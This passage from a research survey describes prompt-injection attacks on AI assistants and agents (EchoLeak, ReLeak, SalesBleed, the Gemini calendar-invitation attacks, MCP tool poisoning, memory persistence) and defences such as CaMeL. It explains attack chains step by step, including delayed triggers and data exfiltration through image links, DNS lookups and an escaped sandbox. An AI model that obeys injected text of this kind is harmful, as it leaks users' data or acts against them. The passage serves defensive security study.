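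Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes the reverse case, an attack on Copilot in which the victim clicks once but types no question. Each attack needs one human action. Maria can learn not to click strange links, but she cannot sensibly avoid asking her assistant questions, so the two attacks call for different precautions.

Aim Labs made both a broad and a narrow claim that EchoLeak was the first of its kind. Ravia's summary calls it the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. The end of the report limits the claim to widely used generative AI products and to attacks that depend on a weakness in the AI, need no specific behaviour from the user and do not restrict which data can leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported the broad claim, citing the researchers as calling EchoLeak "the first zero-click AI vulnerability ever discovered".

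Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bing Chat contradicts the broad claim but not the narrow one, because the user had to open the hostile page and chat about it. Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks* points to another predecessor, Michael Bargury's demonstration at the 2024 Black Hat security conference, in which he got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data. Bargury is Zenity's chief technology officer, so Zenity also has an interest in who gets the credit.

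Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a post named after Aim Labs' report, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. That seems fair, since EchoLeak's main contribution was to combine known methods into a chain. The chain began with a stranger's email, got past several safeguards at once and could extract any data in a workplace assistant's context.

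### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company contained instructions for the model to use the company's internal data. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

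Ravia argued for a new term by analogy with "buffer overflow", which covers several ways a program can write past the end of its allotted memory. Naming one of them, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific defence, a marker value called a canary that shows when the memory has been overwritten. In the same way, a precise name for this kind of prompt injection might lead to a specific defence. Willison saw no new pattern and no need for the term, because the cause was still the mixing of instructions and data.

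The term identifies a useful warning sign, an outside message whose instructions concern data beyond the message. But the comparison with canaries is weak, because a program can check whether a marker value has changed, while a model's output doesn't reliably show which words in the context led it to pick a particular secret. It is also hard to tell what a user has consented to. If a client emails Maria to ask for the latest contract and she tells her assistant to deal with it, the assistant has to use an outsider's words to select an internal file. Aim Labs said it had built a guardrail against scope violations, but Ravia's report contains no test of it.

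### Later leaks

Copilot continued to have similar flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's data on an October 2025 flaw that also scored 9.3 for severity and required no user interaction. Another flaw, described in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), scored 7.1 and required user interaction. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed an attack called CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that it used malicious web addresses and planted false entries in the assistant's persistent memory. Microsoft patched the flaw on its servers.

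SearchLeak, from June 2026, needed a click. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), the victim followed a link to a genuine Microsoft domain, which link filters were unlikely to block. The link carried the attacker's instructions in the part of the address that normally holds the user's own question. The attack also exploited a timing flaw in how the page displayed Copilot's answer. It could expose emails, files and one-time login codes.

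Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with customer records, could be attacked through the public web forms that many companies use to collect contact details from potential customers. Salesforce stores these details as sales leads. In 2025 Noma Security planted instructions in such a form, in an attack it named ForcedLeak. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) explains that the agent followed the instructions when an employee used it to process leads. Salesforce had a list of permitted domains, but one of them had expired. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.4. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reported that by 8 September 2025 Salesforce had stopped its agents from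 sending output to untrusted addresses.

Attackers could still use web forms to reach agents. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security found in April 2026 that public forms could make agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio leak company data. Both companies issued patches. That September, Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, which again began with a sales lead.

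SalesBleed took data out through domain-name lookups. Before a computer contacts a website, it asks the domain name system for the site's numerical address. A lookup for a name under the attacker's domain normally reaches a server the attacker controls, so data written into the name can arrive even if no page loads. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported that this got around Salesforce's control on untrusted addresses. Zenity extracted company names and deal sizes in its test, and the agent's query tool could have reached contacts and other records. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August. Poireault describes the attack as needing no interaction from the victim, but Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, says the planted text waited until an employee asked the AI to process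 the record, which puts SalesBleed in the same grade as EchoLeak.

The evidence for a leak from Grok, xAI's chatbot, is weaker. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that an ordinary request to summarise a web page could send the user's chat history to an attacker. The page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. Filters that only read text could not detect the instructions, but Grok decrypted them by running code in its sandbox, a restricted environment for programs. The decrypted instructions then entered the context as the output of Grok's own code, which Adversa AI says the model trusted more than the web page. Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The company has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells security for agents. It also withheld the text of the working attack, and the flaw has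 not been independently confirmed.

On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced them. They all began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary work question, but the data left in three different ways:

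- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar route.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link loaded with data. Microsoft's background processing of the file then sent the data out, one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.
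- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server. Microsoft's documentation guarantees that this code sandbox has no network traffic in or out, but the researchers broke the isolation.

Microsoft scored the sandbox flaw 8.6, up from an initial 7.4. The public records for the other two flaws were still empty when the news came out, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Cato reported all three between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no victims.

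| Case | Entry point | What makes the agent read the text | Way out | Clicks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Copilot, June 2025 | Email | User asks a related question | Image address, forwarded by a Teams service | None |
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce, September 2025 | Public web form | Employee has the agent process leads | Expired domain still on the permitted list | None on a link |
| SearchLeak, Copilot, June 2026 | Link with instructions in its search query | User follows the link | Image address, forwarded by Bing | One |
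| Grok chat-history leak, August 2026 | Web page with encrypted instructions | User asks for a summary of the page | Tool with internet access | None |
| SalesBleed, Agentforce, September 2026 | Public web form | Employee asks the agent to process the record | Domain-name lookups | None |
| ReLeak, Copilot, December 2026 | Email | User asks an ordinary work question | Bing, a generated file, or the code sandbox | None |

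Every attack in the table except SearchLeak depended on a normal request from the user. None of these cases involved an agent that ran without any human action.

### Closing the exits

Most of these fixes blocked a route by which data could leave. A browser that blocks a server does so however the attacker words the prompt, whereas different wording may get past a classifier or a model. Reddy and Gujral recommend a short list of permitted domains with no wildcards, and a proxy that fetches only addresses carrying a valid signature. In their table of defences, the network controls are among the few measures they expect to stop zero-click theft, but they ran no experiments to test this.

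It is hard to identify every route by which data can leave. Microsoft had to consider link notations that its filter did not recognise, services that forwarded requests, software that processed files in the background, and a flaw in a sandbox. New features created some of these routes. For example, Copilot could leak data through a file only once it could create files. Salesforce blocked untrusted addresses in 2025, but a year later researchers got data out through lookups.

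Blocking one route by which data can leave also leaves the model just as likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text. The official record for EchoLeak lists the flaw under a standard category for software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in data it passes on. That category fits the mishandled link, which contained special punctuation that a better filter could have caught, but not the email, which consisted of ordinary sentences with no special elements to neutralise.

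The other main fix is to keep outside email away from the model. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some situations. They propose also sorting sources by level of trust and answering each question from only one level, including outside material only when the user asks for it. They say EchoLeak would then fail by design, although their table lists a similar measure as unable to stop zero-click theft. Their claim is more convincing than the table, at least for questions answered only from internal sources, because an email that never enters the context cannot direct the model.

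Such a rule would hinder Maria considerably, because much of her work is answering outsiders. When she does ask about a client's email, the earlier conversation may still be in the context, where an attacker could steal it. The rule also depends on correct labels. A sales lead looks like an internal record because the company stores it in its own database, but a stranger wrote it. Labeling text only by where it is stored would have let SalesBleed through.

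Microsoft and Salesforce have mostly responded by fixing each reported flaw. After both EchoLeak and ReLeak, Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything. This is reasonable for each flaw on its own, particularly as neither attack has any known victims. Cato, quoted by Faisal, judged that "too little progress has been made" in the year between them. Cato sells AI security products and published no success rates that would show whether Copilot followed instructions in hostile emails less often in 2026 than in 2025. But all three ReLeak chains got past Microsoft's injection defences, so the first step of EchoLeak still worked after more than a year of repairs.

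Such flaws are also getting easier to find. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Microsoft could use the same method to find routes for data theft before attackers do, but attackers need only one that it has missed.

Blocking every outgoing request would not stop all attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' scenario, the hostile email kept the user from seeing an urgent message, and no data left the mailbox.

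## 2025: assistants made to act with their users' authority

By 2025, Google's Gemini assistant could delete appointments, open apps on a phone and operate home devices. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a stranger could trigger all of these actions with calendar invitations.

The attacker needed only the victim's email address, because the instructions fit in the invitation's title. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, from known senders only, or only after the user replies. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default setting, and noted that even with the known-senders setting, a spouse, boss or former friend might count as a known sender.

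The title had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because it requires a user action, but one that people perform several times a day. Under this report's definition, it is a zero-click attack of the same grade as EchoLeak.

### One agent reads, another acts

Gemini consisted of several agents. A model called the orchestrator interacted with the user, planned a series of tasks and assigned each one to a specialised agent with its own tools. The Calendar agent could list, add and delete events, the Home agent controlled household devices, and on Android phones a Utilities agent could open other apps.

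Google had two rules to contain a compromised agent. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's context stayed private, with only its output visible to the orchestrator. A hostile calendar invitation should therefore have been unable to control a home's windows, because the Calendar agent had no tool for windows and could not call the Home agent.

However, the Calendar agent's output had to include the titles of events, since the user had asked for them. According to Nassi and colleagues, the attack went as follows:

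1. The user asks Gemini about the week's events.
2. The orchestrator starts the Calendar agent, which returns the titles, including the attacker's.
3. Gemini lists the events. The orchestrator's context now contains an instruction to use the Home agent when the user next says something like "thanks".
4. The user thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator has the Home agent open the windows.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Nassi co-wrote, explains that the delay gets round a safeguard known as plan-then-execute. Under this safeguard, the orchestrator plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any untrusted material, and does not change the plan afterwards, so the hostile title cannot add a step. But the safeguard covers only one request at a time. When the user says thanks, the orchestrator makes a new plan based on the conversation,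 which now includes the hostile title.

The researchers used the same method to turn on a boiler and the lights. They also used the Utilities agent to open a web page that revealed the phone's rough location, and to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker. In another test, they sent two invitations. One made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the other made it open that address, which sent six titles to an outside server.

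In these cases, the attacker borrowed authority in stages. The text came in through an agent that controlled a calendar and took effect through one that controlled a house. In the Zoom case, the attack went beyond Gemini's own agents and used a separate app's camera permission. No agent had to break the rule against starting another. Researchers have since formally studied how agents that are secure separately can be insecure together.

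### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard that rates cyber threats to cars. They scored each attack's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They rated opening a home's windows as critical, because someone could then photograph the resident or a burglar could climb in.

The researchers scored likelihood as the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3. A typical attack got 3 points for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for the knowledge required (an email address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction. The average is 2.5, and they call any score of 2.4 or higher "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is to attempt. It doesn't include how often Gemini followed the instructions, and the paper gives no success rates.

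The paper's headline result is that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but its individual ratings put ten of 14 (71%) in that range. The researchers did not demonstrate every threat themselves. They relied on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger for false entries in Gemini's long-term memory, and they inferred from their email-theft attack that a self-spreading worm was possible. The attacks on household devices and Zoom are better established because the researchers filmed them working on their own accounts.

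### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement printed in the paper, Google lists wider use of confirmations for risky operations, better removal of suspicious links, and a classifier to filter out hostile instructions. It tested these changes internally by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. Google calls the scenarios "theoretical" in the statement, although it had seen video of the attacks on working products.

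For actions in the home, user confirmations probably matter most. If the user must confirm before a window opens, an attack that opens it is no longer zero-click. As long as ordinary software triggers the confirmation, the attacker cannot bypass it by changing the wording of the invitation.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated that their own list of safeguards would reduce the likelihood of attacks to "unlikely" and leave no threat rated above medium. They assumed, without testing it, that an attacker would then need doctoral-level skill in AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of work. The new scores average 1.17, and "unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would have put the attacks in a higher category. In December 2025 a flaw called GeminiJack, which Brodt and colleagues include in their review, made the business version of Gemini leak company data through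 a shared document, invitation or email.

One proposed safeguard is to run each request twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. This would catch the attack that opened the windows. It would also make Maria's assistant ask for confirmation whenever an email properly affects what it does, such as when she asks it to book a time that a client proposed.

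### Tools that change how other tools behave

The Gemini attack came in through data, but an attacker can also supply a tool. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each service runs a server that offers tools. The model learns about a tool from its name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. The harness puts the descriptions from all connected servers into the context, so the model reads them even if it never uses the tools.

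On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described an attack it named "tool poisoning". The security company built a tool for adding two numbers, whose description contained instructions for the agent to read private files first and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. Cursor, a coding agent, sent the user's login keys to the tool's server. It asked the user for approval first, but the dialog did not show the full input.

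Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack in which the agent never called the hostile tool. The user had connected the agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server that offered a fact of the day. The second server's tool had a harmless description when the user approved it, but the server replaced that description on its next launch, and the agent's software did not tell the user. The new description contained false rules for using WhatsApp, which required the agent to send every message to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. When the user next sent a message, the agent followed those rules through the genuine server.

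The user's approval of the fact-of-the-day tool controlled only whether that tool could run. But the tool's description influenced the model, which also chose the inputs for every other tool. Running the hostile server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the server only needed to supply that description.

The agent still asked the user to approve the outgoing message, so this attack was not strictly zero-click. But the dialog showed a bare phone number and what seemed to be a short greeting, with the stolen history far to the right, out of view. If an allow rule had covered sending messages, the user would not have seen the dialog at all.

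In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no hostile server and instead sent the victim a WhatsApp message. The message made the agent leak the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt the text and found the attack somewhat harder. They suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of training like OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. If so, a poisoned tool description has an advantage over a hostile email, which the agent reads as a tool result.

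Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, having the agent's software detect any change to them, and controlling the flow of data between servers. Detecting changes would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp attack, but it would not catch a description that was hostile from the start. Showing users the full descriptions might not help either, since few users are likely to read every one in full. Controls on data flow could limit the damage in both cases. Invariant Labs sells software of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them.

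Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a poisoned tool description that takes effect only when the user types a phrase such as "thank you", much like the Gemini invitations. Here, though, the delay lets more conversation build up for the attacker to steal. The attacker can also set the description to take effect only when something valuable appears, such as a password for software.

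### Text that comes back in later sessions

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's text lasts only as long as a conversation or a connection to a server. Many assistants also keep a long-term memory, such as "Saved Info" in Gemini, so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. The assistant usually has a tool for adding entries. If hostile text makes it save one, the harness loads that entry into later sessions, even if the original email or web page is no longer available.

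Greshake and colleagues had shown this in 2023 with an application they built. In September 2024, Rehberger did it to ChatGPT, using a web page to plant a memory entry that made the assistant leak later conversations. The next month he planted an entry that told ChatGPT to keep fetching new commands from a page he controlled, so he could change what the assistant did without attacking it again.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish hostile text saved in an assistant's memory from hostile text that stays in a mailbox or document store and returns only when a search finds it. EchoLeak's email, for example, had to match the employee's question to be retrieved. A memory entry enters the context whatever the user asks. Brodt and colleagues write that this guarantees reactivation, but the model will read the entry again and may still not obey it.

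An agent may also trust text more once it is saved to memory. Narayan, Singh and Baskar (2026) point out in *The Chronos Vulnerability*, a survey with no experiments of its own, that an agent treats its memory as its own internal state, whereas a web page is plainly from outside. The saved entry is a form of promoted text, because the agent loses the record of who wrote the words when it saves them. The configuration files that coding agents read at startup can similarly preserve hostile text.

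To prevent this, Nassi and colleagues propose that an assistant not update its memory after using a tool that reads outside data. Software can easily enforce this rule because it does not have to judge the text. Maria would lose some convenience, since her assistant could no longer read a client's email and remember the client's new address.

### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

An attacker can misuse an agent's authority without giving the model any hostile text. Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's browser extension, which can read and act on websites where the user is logged in. In spring 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw in it called ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, including one inserted by another extension, and the script could send Claude any prompt.

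Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three of these tasks have Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A task starts when the user clicks a specific button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Manifold Security found that Claude's extension did not check this. Another extension could create the button, fake the click and start one of the tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Claude's extension could not reliably tell a user's request from a malicious script's.

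The Hacker News (2026) reports that in the default mode the user still had to approve the task. Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 in that mode and 9.6 if the user had switched on "Act without asking". Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, but The Hacker News unpacked the current version in July and found the code unchanged. The article explains how an attacker could start a task, but not how they would collect what Claude read.

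Manifold stretched the term too far by classifying the flaw as indirect prompt injection on the grounds that the attacker triggers one of the prompts. Anthropic wrote the prompts, and no text by the attacker reaches the model. A model that resisted every injection would still carry out the task, since the request looks exactly like one from the user. The flaw worked the same way with three different Claude models. Manifold proposed fixing it with one line of code that rejects fake clicks, but no comparable fix exists for prompt injection.

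The attack also requires the victim to have already installed a malicious extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, whereas an attacker using calendar invitations needs only the victim's email address.

Similar problems continued to appear. In late August, GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported the extension's general release to paying users, with built-in defences against prompt injection. Those defences do not stop fake clicks. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a weakness found in September that also affected agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, so the problem was not limited to Anthropic. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could make the Claude Desktop app run code, even on another computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic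 is retiring Dispatch, the feature that made this possible, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same basic design.

### Is prompt injection a kind of malware?

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has outgrown its name. They call prompts that behave like malicious software "promptware", and describe attacks with a "kill chain", a model that security teams use to divide an intrusion into stages. Their version has seven:

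1. *Initial access*: the attacker's text enters the context, which is prompt injection proper.
2. *Privilege escalation*: the text overcomes the model's training or instructions to refuse, which is commonly called jailbreaking.
3. *Reconnaissance*: the model finds out for the attacker which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. *Persistence*: the text survives in a memory or document store.
5. *Command and control*: the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker.
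6. *Lateral movement*: the attack spreads to other agents, apps or people.
7. *Actions on objective*: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out data or opening a window.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. "Privilege escalation" is used in another sense here, to mean making the model willing to do something it could already do.

The researchers applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did. No case had more than five. Researchers have thus demonstrated more elaborate attacks, but the sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, so it is weak evidence of what criminals do.

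The stage counts also depend on generous labels. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak as persistent because its email stayed in a mailbox, as any hostile email does until somebody deletes it. They count the delayed trigger in the Gemini attack as privilege escalation, although it bypassed a rule about planning rather than a refusal by the model. A longer chain is not necessarily more dangerous, either. Ordinary malware usually runs the same way each time, whereas injected text works only if the model follows it. An attack that needed the model to comply five times, with an independent 80% chance each time, would succeed about a third of the time.

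Hardy's confused deputy better explains why these attacks work. Gemini's orchestrator had its user's authority but could not identify whose instructions it was carrying out. The same explanation fits the WhatsApp attack and the Claude for Chrome attack, though the latter is not promptware because no prompt from the attacker triggers it. It also suggests a remedy, which is to tie each use of authority to the party who requested it.

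But Hardy's compiler made one bad write and stopped, whereas some attacks on assistants persist or spread. A malicious memory entry can return in every session, and in Morris II, a 2024 demonstration, a hostile email made assistants copy it into the messages they sent. The comparison with malware is useful for these attacks because it suggests that after Maria deletes a hostile email, someone should also check her assistant's memory and outgoing mail. It also exposed gaps in the available defences: Brodt and colleagues found plenty of work on the first two stages, but only three kinds of defence against command and control, three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

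The kill chain is therefore a useful checklist for limiting and cleaning up an attack, but it adds little to Hardy's account of the cause. The researchers count five stages in the Gemini attack, but the attack depended on the orchestrator starting the Home agent for someone other than the user. Nassi and colleagues suggest that once the assistant has read outside data, it should need the user's confirmation to start other agents. This rule would have kept the windows shut, but an assistant that handles Maria's mail reads outside data almost all the time, so it would need her confirmation almost every time it started another agent.

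## 2025 to 2026: keeping untrusted text away from the agent's plan

Maria would have to confirm far fewer actions if software could tell which ones a stranger's text had influenced. Starting in 2025, several research groups built agents around this idea. They assumed that hostile text would sometimes deceive the model, and designed the surrounding software to limit what the deception could achieve. Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* reproduces a statement of this view from a June 2025 paper, which argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models, so developers should limit what an agent can do.

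### Two rules for combining abilities

The simplest defenses limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. If an agent lacks any one of these, an attacker cannot use injected text to make it leak private data.

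Copilot had all three at the time of EchoLeak, and so does Maria's assistant. A single tool can provide all three. An MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. The usual fix is to stop the agent from sending data out, but Willison observed that this doesn't help a user who recreates the combination by connecting tools from several companies. He also distrusted products that detect injections, because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

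The trifecta covers only data theft, and the calendar invitation that opened a home's windows sent no data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of attack. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Meta took the name from a guideline for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. That guideline lets code combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

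Meta's main example is an email assistant much like Maria's. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any private data, or get a person to check drafts before sending them to untrusted recipients. An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal files. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. It concedes that people may approve without looking, and that approval doesn't suit agents working in the background.

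Software can enforce either rule without judging any text, but the rules are coarse. Maria's assistant needs all three properties to answer a client and attach the right contract, so under Meta's rule she would have to approve every such reply. Information-flow control allows finer rules by tracking individual pieces of data. A rule might let a client's email affect the wording of a reply but not the choice of recipient. Software labels the data, keeps the labels attached when a program copies or combines it, and checks them before the data goes anywhere.

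### CaMeL: a planner, a reader and an interpreter

Willison (2023) had already proposed part of the solution in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The pattern uses two language models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while the reader processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's answers under names, so the planner can refer to an answer by name without receiving its content. If an email contains an instruction to delete all of the user's mail, only the reader receives that instruction, and it cannot delete anything.

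This leaves a gap, because the reader's answers become inputs to the agent's actions. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and send him a document. Hidden text in the messages could make the reader return the attacker's address, and the agent would then send the document to the attacker even though the plan was correct.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which combines the two models with information-flow control. Willison welcomed it and acknowledged that it addressed a flaw in his own design. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a later extension, CaMeL handles a request like this:

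1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program for it in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables whose contents the planner never sees.
3. When the program needs to extract something from text, the interpreter calls the reader, which returns an item of the specified type, such as an email address.
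4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and tracks which other values it depends on.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function inspects the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The labels in CaMeL are called capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they stay attached to the data and restrict where it may go. Both kinds let software separate things that a confused deputy mixes up.

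The design gives the agent control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as requiring the agent's tool calls to follow a program determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may influence which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot create a new one. This holds even if neither model recognises an attack.

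### One request, with and without hidden text

Peters-Gill and colleagues used the request "Send a summary of all job applicant info to Julie on Slack." Suppose it goes to a single CaMeL agent with tools for the applicant database, Slack and email. The planner writes a program that fetches the applicants' records, has the reader summarise them, and sends the summary to Julie on Slack. If the database contains no hostile text, Julie gets an accurate summary.

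Suppose one applicant's record contains hidden instructions to email all the records to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read them and might then call the email tool. In CaMeL, the planner finishes the program before anything opens the database, and the program has no email step. The reader sees the instructions and may try to follow them, but it has no email tool, and the interpreter treats whatever it returns as a summary.

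The attacker can still affect the summary and anything else that the reader supplies:

| Aim of the hidden text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the records to an outsider | Fails | The program has no email step |
| Send the summary to someone other than Julie | Fails | The recipient's name comes from the user's request |
| Change the recipient when the user asks to send it to "the manager named in the records" | Works unless a policy refuses | The reader supplies the recipient |
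| Praise one applicant or leave out another | Can work | The summary depends on the hidden text, and Julie is allowed to read it |

A policy could require the recipient to be entitled to read the records. This would block an outsider's address but not the wrong manager's, if that manager also has access. Labels also cannot establish whether a summary is true.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that the summary could contain an instruction aimed at its human reader, such as one telling Julie to forward a file. They list other gaps too. CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, although someone may have tricked the user into entering it. A program's timing or errors can reveal secrets. A company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain policies for all of them.

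CaMeL also checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, and the program may already have done a lot of work by then. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs. It translates the program into a simplified model, then uses a model checker to search every path through that model. For instance, a security team could require that an agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks this rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner, which writes a new program. Because the model simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

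### Secured agents can be insecure together

In their own test of the Julie request, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the work among three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. An orchestrator received the request, a database agent fetched the records, and a notification agent could send Slack messages and email. When the database contained hidden text, the notification agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed it to an outside address.

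The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs as they did without the attack. The failure occurred when the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its planner read the hidden text and wrote a program with an extra email step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and it is another case of promoted text.

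They also prove that the problem affects any hierarchy of two or more agents that can pass tool results to one another, if at least one tool returns untrusted data. In any such hierarchy, untrusted data shapes the system's plan for at least one request, even when every agent has control-flow integrity by itself, though not every request is necessarily exploitable. Securing agents separately also stopped all five trials of a different attack, which tried to use public data to make a database agent open a private database.

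Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the summary has to be sent as a variable, which the receiving agent's planner can use but not read. The variable keeps its labels, so policies still apply to it in the next agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator directs two to four specialised agents. They ran each of five models on 949 tasks that included an attack. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of these tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents had no data policies, so the figures measure only the effect of protecting the plan.

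GPT-4.1, at 36.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 24.6%, account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 had no failures even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks adapted to it might succeed. The measured improvement from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, about nine successful attacks in 4,745 tasks. All of them involved boundary laundering, so multi-CaMeL's main advantage is that it closes a known attack route.

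CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, using it in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better planners write better programs in advance, so these reductions may continue to shrink.

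Most failures happened because the planner had to finish the program before seeing any data. When an ordinary agent finds something unexpected, it can make another tool call, but a CaMeL agent can only take a branch that its planner anticipated. In some runs, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, which the rest of the program used as if it were correct.

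The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence, such as when untrusted data determines whether the program changes a variable. The variable may then keep a trusted label that it should have lost, and multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

Maria would notice the loss of flexibility most when an email sets out the task. If a client emails to ask for a contract and a corrected invoice, and she tells her assistant to deal with the email, the planner can't determine what to fetch. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) say such designs are fundamentally limited because they struggle when untrusted data specifies the steps.

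### Planning for an unseen screen

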